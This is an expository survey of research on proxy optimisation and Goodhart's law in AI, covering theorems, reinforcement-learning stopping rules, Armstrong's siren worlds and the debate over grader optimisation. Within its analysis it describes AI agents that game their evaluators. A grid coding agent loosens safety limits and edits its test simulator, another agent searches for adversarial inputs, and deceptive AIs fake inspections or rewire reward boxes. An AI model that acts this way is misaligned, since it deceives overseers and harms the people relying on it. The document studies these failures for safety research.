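One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and videos. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers score the system only on revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being,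 so that V is 16. As the system shifts resources equally from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, V rises to 20, when all four features equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

An omitted feature at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, because the floor might be high or the feature might matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the damage has no limit under a compactness condition: for every level u, the states that are feasible (C ≤ 0, ignoring the floors) and worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either infeasible or worth less than u. Under this condition, fully optimising any score that omits a feature pushes true value V to or below any chosen level, however low, provided the omitted feature's floor is low enough. Without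 the condition, this isn't guaranteed. The usual reason for the condition to hold is diminishing returns, which make the agent give up more and more of one thing for less and less of another.

### A two-feature example

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines the theorem with an example small enough to work by hand. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and V = x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the agent can reach any state with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the score is U = x.

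The best reachable state is x = y = 3.32, where V is 6.64. The agent instead goes to the state with the most happiness, which is x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the world starts at (3, 3) and the agent leaves beauty alone until it runs out of resources, it takes this route:

| Happiness x (the score U) | Beauty y | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
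| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness requires giving up two units of beauty. An agent that cares only about happiness has no reason to refuse that trade.

If the world starts at (2, 2), V is 4. The agent can raise happiness to 4 without changing beauty, which brings V to 6. It then follows the same route as before, which lowers V to 4.25. In both cases, stopping earlier would have been better. But people end up slightly better off than they began when the world starts at (2, 2), and much worse off when it starts at (3, 3).

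### Conditions for harm

Neth uses this example to argue that compactness is the wrong condition because it is too weak to explain why optimisation does damage. The example satisfies compactness, yet V rises from (2, 2) because beauty can't fall below zero. The theorem shows only that the agent would do great harm if the floors were low enough.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out every V that has a lower bound. If V never falls below some level, then every state within the resource limit is worth at least that level, and these states extend downwards without end when we ignore the floors. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, although the agent behaves exactly as before and people like the result no better.

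Neth proposes two replacements.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every reachable state where V is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every reachable state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one.

Full optimisation drives all omitted features to their floors. Minimal Balance therefore implies that the agent misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it makes things worse than they are now. The example satisfies Minimal Balance from any starting state. It satisfies Actual Balance from (3, 3), where V is 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not from (2, 2), where V is only 4. Both conditions depend only on how V ranks states, so they also apply to a V with a lower limit.

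These are better conditions, but Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know the agent will reduce beauty to zero, the question is whether a world without beauty could be better than the present one, and Actual Balance assumes that it couldn't. Neth supports it by suggesting that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. For example, a university department that maximises its publication count may gain at first by publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for a total loss of significance.

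The assumption is harder to defend for an agent that greatly expands what is possible. Suppose the agent finds more resources, so that the limit in the example rises from 20 to 100. Happiness alone can then raise V to 6.63, so people would no longer be worse off than they were at (3, 3), where V was 6, though they would still be far below the best available, which is now 11.3. If V were instead x multiplied by y, losing all beauty would reduce V from 9 to 0, however much happiness the extra resources produced. The harm therefore depends on whether large gains in what the score includes can make up for losing what it omits, which the theorems do not settle.

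Both results also describe the end of a process and don't establish how soon V starts to fall. Neth accepts this but adds that it would be foolish to hope we are all dead before V falls.

### Updating the score

People could change the score as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in V from a small increase in the feature, divided by the increase in cost. If the score covers the most sensitive features, and the agent reduces other features only as much as it must to increase these, then small increases in U also raise V. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty are equally sensitive at (3, 3). At (4, 2), beauty is four times as sensitive as happiness, so by then people should have switched the score to beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if people keep updating the score to cover the most and least sensitive features, and the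 agent holds everything else constant, the world converges to the best reachable state.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and its effect on V, even though they usually use a simplified score because they can't do that. The agent would also have to hold constant many features that nobody can measure. Neth prefers a less demanding rule he calls "chill optimization", in which people stop the agent once they notice things getting worse.

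### Why value rises before it falls

In Neth's example, V rose until the agent ran out of resources. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning and explains it geometrically.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for each action and learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on the distant future. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's expected total reward. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which total reward increases fastest.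 The angle θ between the directions for the true reward V and the proxy reward U measures how far apart the two rewards are.

Suppose the agent starts inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of U. If θ is less than 90°, this also raises V. Eventually the agent reaches a face and can't continue in the same direction, so it slides along the face in a direction that still raises U but may lower V.

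In a two-dimensional example, let U and V have the same strength and lie 60° apart, and let the agent hit a wall whose perpendicular lies halfway between them. Before the wall, each step raises U by 1 and V by 0.5. Along the wall, each step raises U by 0.5 and lowers V by 0.5. The only difference the agent can notice is that U rises more slowly.

The slower rise in U is also the basis for a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know only that V lies within an angle θ of U. If the agent is moving at an angle ψ to U, then in the worst case it is moving at an angle ψ + θ to V, and V falls if this exceeds 90°. V therefore can't fall while cos ψ ≥ sin θ. Since cos ψ is the gain in U per unit of distance, relative to the largest possible gain, Karwowski and colleagues tell the agent to stop at the first step where

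(gain in U) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖U‖,

where ‖U‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector within the space of policies. In the example, sin 60° is 0.87. The gain is 1 before the wall and 0.5 along it, so the agent stops at the wall.

This rule is cautious because it guards against losses under every possible true reward within the angle θ. If V had been 60° from U on the opposite side, every step along the wall would have raised V by 1, and stopping would have missed the most valuable part of the route.

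Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea on 30,400 cases in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They paired random true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. In 19.3% of cases, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation pressure increased. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often developers' proxies fail. The results do show that true reward doesn't always fall when an agent fully optimises a wrong proxy.

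The geometry also explains why more pressure brings more risk. Each time the agent meets a new face, it changes direction and gains less U per step, which leaves more room for V to fall. But the stopping rule depends on a reliable upper bound for θ. If the designers underestimate the angle, the agent may do as much damage as one that never stops.

### Passing a test and still being catastrophic

Developers would like to test an agent's values before they deploy it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how strict such a test would have to be in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume an ideal test that covers every possible state of the world and limits how often U may differ from V. The forum post *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic* presents this as a model of one-time alignment techniques, after which nobody corrects the agent.

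Cross and colleagues define an optimiser broadly. It takes a score U, a starting distribution over states and a power k ≥ 0, and produces a new distribution over states. When k = 0, the distribution doesn't change. As k increases, the expected score never falls. As k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on the states with the highest available U, and the expected score approaches that maximum. One example multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kU) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

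U is called *catastrophic* if the expected true value converges to the lowest value of any state as k goes to infinity, for every such optimiser and every starting distribution. It is η-catastrophic if the expected true value ends at or below η. The definition is demanding because a score that ruins the world under only some optimisers doesn't count.

Cross and colleagues prove two results for a setting with finitely many states, where V and U both lie between 0 and 1 and a score passes the test if it differs from V on at most a fraction β of the states.

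- **Theorem 4.1.** If V is not the same everywhere and no state is perfect (V < 1 in all of them), some catastrophic score passes the test exactly when β is at least 1/(number of states).
- **Theorem 4.2.** If V takes at least three different values, some catastrophic score passes exactly when β is at least (number of perfect states + 1)/(number of states).

The proofs construct the bad score directly. When no state is perfect, they copy V and change the worst state's score to 1. This score contains only one error, so only a test that allows no errors excludes it. If some states are perfect, they would tie with the worst state at the top, so the bad score must also lower all of their scores. The more outcomes people would be fully satisfied with, the more errors the test can safely allow.

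Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Trains | True value V | Score U |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The score is correct for three of the four states, so it passes with β = 1/4. If the agent starts with all four equally likely and uses the exponential optimiser above, the expected true value is 0.5 at k = 0, 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. The number of states doubles with each extra switch, so twenty switches give more than a million states, and a score that is correct for 99.9999% of them can still rate the worst one highest.

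Cross and colleagues prove a starker result for states that vary continuously. A catastrophic score exists however small an error rate the test allows, even if the test doesn't count small disagreements as errors. They build it by adding a very thin spike to the score at the worst state.

### How likely are the bad scores?

These theorems prove that some catastrophic score passes the test, but not that training would ever produce it. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this: they describe the spiked score as unnatural and expect that, with a strict test, the most natural scores would be well aligned.

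The probability depends on how the errors arise. Suppose training gets one of the four railway states wrong, chosen at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The crash scores highest only if training picks that state and scores it above 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time. Now suppose there are a million states, the best worth 0.9, and training gives random scores to a thousand of them. Some of those thousand will almost certainly score above 0.9, so the agent will choose a state that training got wrong. But that state will be a random one rather than the worst. With random errors, people would therefore lose the benefits of the search, whereas the catastrophe that Cross and colleagues define requires errors that favour the worst states in particular.

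The size of the errors matters as much as their number. If U is within ε of V in *every* state, then the state with the highest U has a V at most 2ε below the best available, because the agent overrates its choice by at most ε and underrates the best state by at most ε. A test that limited the largest error would rule out catastrophe. The theorems depend on a test that limits only how often errors larger than some tolerance occur. A test that limits the largest error can't rely on sampling, which can miss rare large errors.

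*Formalizing the fragility of values* similarly argues that small changes in values usually have small effects, for example when the loss is a convex function of the outcome. It still predicts that, under plausible optimisation, a substantial fraction of the approximate values an AI might acquire would be catastrophic and another substantial fraction would turn out well.

Neth's example shows both possibilities. Suppose the score counts happiness (x) twice as much as beauty (y), so that U = 2x + y. The agent then chooses x = 3.74 and y = 2.74, which gives a V of 6.47, only slightly below the maximum of 6.64. The agent doesn't give up beauty entirely until the weight on happiness reaches 19.

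Cross and colleagues consider scores that include every feature but trade them off wrongly. They prove that, if the features can't grow without limit, some such score is η-catastrophic exactly when there is a state worth η or less in which no feature can rise without another falling. In Neth's example, the least valuable such state is worth 4.25, so maximising any score that increases with both features leads to a state worth at least 4.25. Including all the right features therefore limits the damage, but by how much depends on which states are possible.

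Small errors can also add up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple case in which a reward function slightly conflates what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means, and optimising it gives very poor results. To see how this could happen, suppose someone wants an agent to buy a house, which is worth 5, and the reward also includes 0.01 for every step at which the agent has money in the bank. An agent that never buys the house collects 10 over 1,000 steps, so the total error is twice the value of the house.

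### How much information a safe objective needs

Cross and colleagues show that *some* bad score can pass a test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a much stronger kind of result, about *every* score that contains too little information, under special assumptions. In its model, a designer chooses a score for outcomes before anyone knows the details of the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected score.

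They measure the result against two baselines, on a scale where true value runs from −1 to 1.

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true value that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or about what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. That is useless, but it leaves the world as it was.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected true value that results when a fully capable agent maximises a score unrelated to what the designer wants. Such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Marklund and colleagues expect this value to be close to zero and far below contemporary value.

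An outcome counts as catastrophic if expected true value is below a safety threshold set between these baselines. Therefore, only a skilled agent can cause a catastrophe in this model.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, people continue to run the grid as they do now. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted. Suppose instead that it skilfully maximises a score based on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes raise its score but make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

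The designer could forbid these particular tricks but would have to anticipate a vast number of others. To measure how much the designer has to specify, Marklund and colleagues define an outcome's *attainability* as the probability that a capable agent trying to produce exactly that outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, t the safety threshold, and b the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Their Theorem 1 states that if the agent's expected true value is at least t, the score must contain at least

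(1/a) · [ t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)) ]

bits of information about what the designer wants.

The proof for a simple case shows where the two factors come from. It divides the outcomes at random into 1/a groups and assumes that the environment will make just one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the score has to rank a safe outcome first in enough of the groups. The expression in square brackets is the information needed, for each group, to raise the chance of a safe top-ranked outcome from b, the chance with an arbitrary score, to t. What the designer specifies for one group doesn't help with the others, so the amounts add up.

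Some numbers show how large the bound is. Take a threshold of 0.5.

| Baseline term b | Attainability a | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits (290 kilobytes) |
| 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9.0 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits (290 megabytes) |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits (290 terabytes) |

With a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits. If people supplied these bits by saying which of two outcomes they prefer, each answer would give at most one bit, so they would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is a lot of work but far from impossible. The bound becomes prohibitive only if attainability or the baseline term is far smaller. Attainability matters much more, because the bound grows in proportion to 1/a but only with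 the logarithm of 1/b.

Marklund and colleagues think that the amount of information needed in practice is enormous. In the coding example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound measures the information needed to find *some* safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. If one outcome in a million is safe, finding one takes only about 20 bits. For that factor to reach a terabyte, b would have to be around 1 in 2 to the power of ten trillion. The case for a prohibitive bound therefore depends mainly on attainability.

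Meeting the bound wouldn't make a score safe either, because the bound is the minimum information needed, and a designer could supply far more than that about the wrong things.

### When similar outcomes have similar values

Theorem 1 assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that one blackout is bad then gives no information about another blackout that starts a second later. The proof relies heavily on this assumption, which makes information about one group of outcomes useless for predicting the values of the rest. What people want plainly violates the assumption, and reward models are useful only because values generalise from one case to another.

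Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption in their Theorem 2. They divide outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same true value and the values of different cells are independent. The bound keeps the same form, but a is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, meaning the average probability that a capable agent can bring about any outcome in it. A cell is at least as attainable as the outcomes it contains, so the bound can only stay the same or shrink. If the most attainable cell has an attainability of one in a thousand, the 2.3 million bits become 2,300.

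They argue that in practice the bound would hardly shrink. Suppose the environment is deterministic, so that each policy leads to exactly one outcome, and that in any given environment either all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or none are. The cell is then exactly as likely to be attainable as each outcome in it. If a particular outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, so does its cell.

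The second supposition is doubtful. The histories in which the electricity grid runs reliably for a year differ in the weather, the demand for power and countless details of the logs, but people would value most of them about equally, so they belong in one cell. In a year with a mild winter, the agent can't bring about any of the histories with a harsh one. Each history is attainable only in the rare environment that matches it, but a capable agent could reach the cell in almost any environment. If it could do so in nine environments out of ten, the bound would be 2.6 bits. One such cell is enough, because the bound depends on the most attainable cell.

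The values of real outcomes lie somewhere between being completely independent of one another and agreeing perfectly within neat cells, and Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work. They also prove that a score with very little information can still improve on contemporary value if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Under strong optimisation, their theorems make the difficulty of specifying a safe objective depend on how well judgements of some outcomes carry over to the unfamiliar outcomes that only a very capable agent could reach.

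## Thought experiments and the dispute over agents that seek high scores

Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligent agent, so researchers have used thought experiments to ask what one would do if it could bring about unfamiliar outcomes. Most of the theorems treat the score as a formula written by designers. Many proposals for aligning AI instead rely on a person, or a model of a person, to rate a plan and its predicted results. A person may notice things a formula omits but may also be deceived.

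### Worlds that seduce their inspectors

Stuart Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but that its makers have confined to one task. It designs possible future worlds and shows them to human inspectors, each with a plan for bringing it about. If the inspectors approve a world, the AI carries out the plan honestly. It can do harm only through its choice of worlds to show.

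Such an AI would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which the inspectors find irresistible but which hides enormous suffering. The AI could make it irresistible without anything as crude as hypnosis. The world might look strange and frightening at first but become more appealing with study, so that the inspectors feel they are discovering values they only half knew they had. They would find a satisfying answer to every doubt they raised. The suffering would be in details that no human will ever examine, and a world has plenty of these because it is vastly more complicated than any inspection of it.

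The evil AI's only role is to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search that ranks every possible world by the inspectors' approval will find them even if no one built them.

A search for high-scoring worlds will also come across marketing worlds, in which nobody has hidden anything. A marketing world ranks high because everything in it contributes to looking good, which may leave little room for being good. Armstrong imagines two superintelligences competing for a high rating on some scale of happiness. One looks after people who are really happy and leaves them free. The other controls puppets that can say or seem anything. The puppets will get the higher rating, because happy people spend their time on things other than demonstrating their happiness.

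Extra checks change which worlds score highest, but they don't remove the problem. The score U is the result of the whole inspection, so if the inspectors add an automated test and a summary report, the search favours worlds that pass the test, look good in the report and appeal to the inspectors.

### How large a search is safe

Armstrong proposes searching less. In the discussion of his essay, he supposes that 1 world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and 1 in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world ("siren" for short). The inspectors draw worlds at random and choose the one they rate highest, so they choose a siren whenever the sample contains one.

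| Worlds searched | Acceptable worlds expected | Chance of finding none | Chance of meeting a siren |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 37% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10¹⁰¹ | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 10 billion | practically 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10²⁰ | practically 0 | 63% |
| 10¹²² | 10²² | practically 0 | practically 100% |

A search of 10¹¹⁰ worlds almost surely finds an acceptable world and no siren, while an unlimited search is certain to end with a siren. The safest fixed number of draws is about 4.6 × 10¹⁰¹, which leaves a risk of about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ of finding no acceptable world or meeting a siren. One reader suggested taking the first world that passes inspection instead. The risk is then the ratio of sirens to acceptable worlds, 1 in 10²⁰, and the search always returns a world. Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own version.

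The result depends on invented frequencies. If sirens were more common than acceptable worlds, say 1 in 10⁹⁰, the inspectors would see about ten billion of them before they could expect to find one acceptable world, and no size of search would be safe. Armstrong does give a reason to think sirens are rarer than truly good worlds. A good world only has to be good, while a siren world must contain both misery and the machinery to hide it.

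Nobody could do such a search by random sampling, since 10¹¹⁰ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence would instead work out what the inspectors like and construct a world to match. Its selectivity is easier to state as KL divergence. Reaching an acceptable world takes about 230 nats and reaching a siren takes about 276, so the safe range is about 46 nats wide. An agent that constructs worlds this way could overshoot this range, and its designers don't know where the range begins or ends.

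Armstrong's more practical proposal lets people choose among realistic futures. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as which laws to pass or which charities to support, give about 33 million futures. A set this small is unlikely to contain a marketing world by accident, and if the decisions matter, some of the futures should be good. The restriction fails if one of the decisions switches on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval.

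A reader objected that narrowing the search doesn't necessarily improve the proportion of good worlds. On average, a sample of any size holds one siren for every 10²⁰ acceptable worlds. Armstrong replied that proportions don't matter when the inspectors take the top-ranked world, because a single siren would rank first. The objector is right if the inspectors choose at random from the worlds that pass, but Armstrong is right if they choose the highest-scoring world, provided that sirens do outrank everything else.

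The objection has more force against marketing worlds. The most approved world will differ from the best world, but that alone doesn't make it worse than average. If approval and true value were unrelated among the worlds that pass a basic inspection, the top-ranked one would be as good, on average, as any other that passed. One might hope for better, since inspectors choose their criteria expecting approval to track value. Armstrong therefore needs a reason for approval and value to diverge among the top-ranked worlds. The puppet example provides one, because resources used for display can't be used for anything else. The agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model similarly takes resources from features the score omits. The damage then depends on how many resources the last small gains in approval require, because an agent that wants maximum approval will use however many it takes.

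### An agent that aims at the score

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that designers should not build an agent whose aim is a high score from an evaluator, which they call a grader. Turner calls this design grader optimisation.

Suppose the designers want diamonds. They build an actor, which proposes plans, and an evaluator, which estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. The argument goes like this:

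1. Training succeeds completely, so the actor cares only about getting a high score for its plans.
2. The evaluator, like any that people could build, greatly overrates some plans. These are adversarial inputs, which score highly by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator.
3. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so the actor has an enormous number of adversarial inputs to find. An honest plan scores roughly what its diamonds are worth, while an adversarial input can push the score to its limit.
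4. The actor therefore looks for adversarial inputs, and a more intelligent actor finds better ones.

The actor in this story has exactly the motive its designers intended, a desire for high estimates of diamonds, but the designers wanted actual diamonds. Turner thinks that calling the outcome an instance of Goodhart's law may be accurate but hides this difference between the motive and what the designers wanted. If two people who were fanatical about diamonds became superintelligent, both would still make diamonds even if one preferred pink stones and the other white, whereas an agent that cares about *evaluations* of diamonds would probably make none.

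Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been neglecting school. She can change him in one of two improbable ways. He could become an *evaluation-child*, who cares only about doing what she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or a *value-child*, who cares about working hard and behaving well.

The two boys behave alike until evaluation-child learns more about his mother. She has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates a plan a little higher if it keeps her son near the gym, so he starts spending more time there and less on his work. As he becomes far more intelligent, he searches his model of her for faults. He finds that if he covers a blackboard in certain scribbles and tilts his head at 63 degrees, the model returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to draw the scribbles, since drawing them isn't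 hard work.

Evaluation-child might do worse than scribble by building another superintelligence and instructing it to persuade his mother that building it was a wonderful plan. Turner argues that if building such an AI takes fewer steps than persuading the mother directly, most of the top-scoring plans will involve building one. As an invented example, suppose a plan has 100 steps with ten options at each. If direct persuasion fixes 60 of the steps and building the AI fixes only 40, then 10⁴⁰ plans persuade her directly and 10⁶⁰ build the AI. A boy who picked at random among his top-scoring plans would almost certainly build the AI.

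Turner objects to grader optimisers, not to every use of scores. He does not object to trainers rewarding an agent for touching a diamond, since this may produce an agent that wants diamonds, or to agents that compare plans. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a score, but he would be a grader optimiser only if his one goal were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

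The evaluator does not have to exist physically. An actor can judge plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them, and it can exploit those hypothetical ratings without interacting with Einstein. Even simulated experts who thought about each plan for 5,000 years might read one whose text impaired their thinking and led them to give it a huge score.

One correspondent pointed out that an evaluator can't be exploited if it gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions, such as sitting in a chair and chewing gum in a specified way, and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this exception and limited his claim to cases where people want a good plan that they couldn't have specified themselves, which are the cases for which anyone would want a superintelligence.

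### Values that steer the search

Turner's alternative starts from the view that values are made up of influences on decisions. In his view, a person who values sweets has thousands of small influences, such as a tendency to reach for a sweet on seeing one, or to plan a trip to the shop when hungry. He calls a bundle of such influences a shard. The person would still like sweets if one influence were removed. The mind does not contain a formula for the value of sweets whose output another part of the mind tries to maximize.

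He concludes that values need not withstand a search for their flaws, because they direct the search and are not its target. They influence which plans the agent considers, including plans about what to think about next. Suppose an agent values diamonds, and reading some intricate argument would trick it into giving a worthless plan the maximum score. The agent can ask beforehand whether an hour spent on arguments of that kind will lead to more diamonds than an hour spent on better ways of making them. It expects that the arguments won't, so it gives the plan of looking for such plans a low score and never reads the argument.

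For evaluation-child, looking for such plans scores highly. Turner holds that this difference in motive matters more than how accurate either boy's judgement is.

### Predicting a signal and judging an outcome

Formal models of agents distinguish several things that the story of the two boys treats as one. The standard model of an agent that pursues a signal is AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter. At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it keeps a probability distribution over all computable ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Each environment is a program, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a ten-bit explanation of what AIXI has seen gets 1,024 times the weight of a twenty-bit one. No computer could run AIXI, but it serves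 as an ideal for agents that learn from reward.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau use a thought experiment called the delusion box to show what such an agent does when it can change its own inputs. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to alter what comes in. Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI.

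- The reward-seeking agent programs the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step.
- An agent whose goal is to see certain observations programs the box to show them.
- An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly programs the box to send something predictable.
- An agent that wants to learn about the world leaves the box alone most of the time, because faked inputs teach it nothing about the world behind them.

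Let p be the probability a reward-seeking agent assigns to the box existing, and r its average reward per step if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box earns at least p per step. Leaving it alone earns at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent gets a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). That threshold is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and about 91% if it earns 0.9. The goal-seeking agent prefers to succeed sooner, so it uses the box at a much lower probability. If faking success takes ten fewer steps than achieving it, a probability of about one in a thousand is enough.

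A deluded reward-seeking agent need not be harmless, because it has to fake only its reward and can still see everything else. Ring and Orseau also let the environment alter the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the best policy for the reward-seeking agent is then the same as for an agent whose only goal is survival. They support most of these results with arguments rather than full proofs.

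Daniel Dewey proposed a different design, which Abram Demski calls an observation-utility maximiser. Demski explains it through the box that computes the reward. A reward-seeking agent predicts what the box will output and tries to make that output large. An observation-utility agent uses the box as it is now to judge the futures that the agent predicts. For example, the box might count diamonds but be fooled by glass copies.

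| Plan | Diamonds made (V) | Signal the box will give | Present box's verdict on the predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewire the box | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Make glass copies | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The reward-seeking agent rewires the box that detects diamonds. The observation-utility agent judges possible futures with the present box, so it gains nothing from rewiring, which creates no diamonds for that box to detect. Instead, it makes glass copies that the box mistakes for diamonds. Demski's repair removes the incentive to tamper with the evaluator but leaves the incentive to fool it, which is why Turner denies that the repair answers his objection. Turner's evaluation-child never tampers with his mother's brain. He uses his present model of her to rate possible futures and picks the one with the highest rating.

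An agent that judges futures by its present standard can still delude itself if that standard covers only what the agent sees. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a fixed goal and still uses the delusion box, because the goal concerns observations and the box can fake them. The remedy is to make the standard also cover the agent's actions, so that it can give a lower score to a future in which the agent reprogrammed its own senses.

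Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved results about agents that can rewrite their own goals. In their example, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total can be at most 10.

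A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it replaces the function, collects the full 10 and has no further reason to play chess. A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present function and predicts how the change would affect its play. It declines the change if honest chess would earn 0.5 a step, or 5 in total, and its altered self would play carelessly and earn 1. Everitt and colleagues also describe an *ignorant* agent, which uses its present function but doesn't account for the fact that a rewritten self will act differently. It is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. They prove that every change a realistic agent makes to itself leaves its later choices optimal by its original function.

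This guarantee is strong but narrow. A realistic agent might still hack the chess program to report wins, because the theorem covers changes to the agent's goal and not to its inputs. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the original function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, the agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct the function.

The agent may also turn itself into one that no longer learns, which is a problem for Dewey's fuller proposal. There, the agent is uncertain which utility function is right and updates its beliefs as evidence comes in, so it has to plan using the function it expects to hold later. That looks like the hedonistic agent's mistake. *Value learners & wireheading* explains the difference using a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone can't change its function by physical interference, because a rule fixed in advance specifies how probable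 each utility function is given any history of actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose a related agent that treats its reward as evidence about a utility function. They restrict its actions to remove the incentive to seize the reward signal, without listing every method of seizing it.

Both sides of the dispute over grader optimisation accept that an agent with any of these designs will faithfully pursue a wrong standard if someone gives it one.

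### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, calls Turner's argument important for anyone who plans to build an agent that searches widely for high scores. He rejects the conclusion that designers should give up the approach and asks what the alternative is and why it would avoid the same problem.

Value-child has the right values by assumption. Shah asks how the mother gave them to him, and why she didn't end up with *almost-value-child*, who values doing difficult things that require hard work. That boy enrols in ever harder courses and his grades get worse. Developers who want an agent to value diamonds could make the same mistake. During training, the agent could hold a picture of diamonds up to a camera, be rewarded by a trainer who thinks they are real, and come to value pictures. Or it could learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, which would lead it to make diamonds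 at first and later to fill the universe with quartz. Such an agent has no grader to trick, but it still optimises very hard for the wrong thing.

Such mistakes can affect what an agent learns even when most rewards are correct. Suppose a trainer rewards 10,000 plans, of which 100 only looked as if they had produced diamonds. The goal "make diamonds" explains 9,900 of the rewards, while "make what the trainer takes for diamonds" explains all 10,000. This suggests that training meant to produce value-child could produce evaluation-child, although which goal an agent learns also depends on which is easier to learn.

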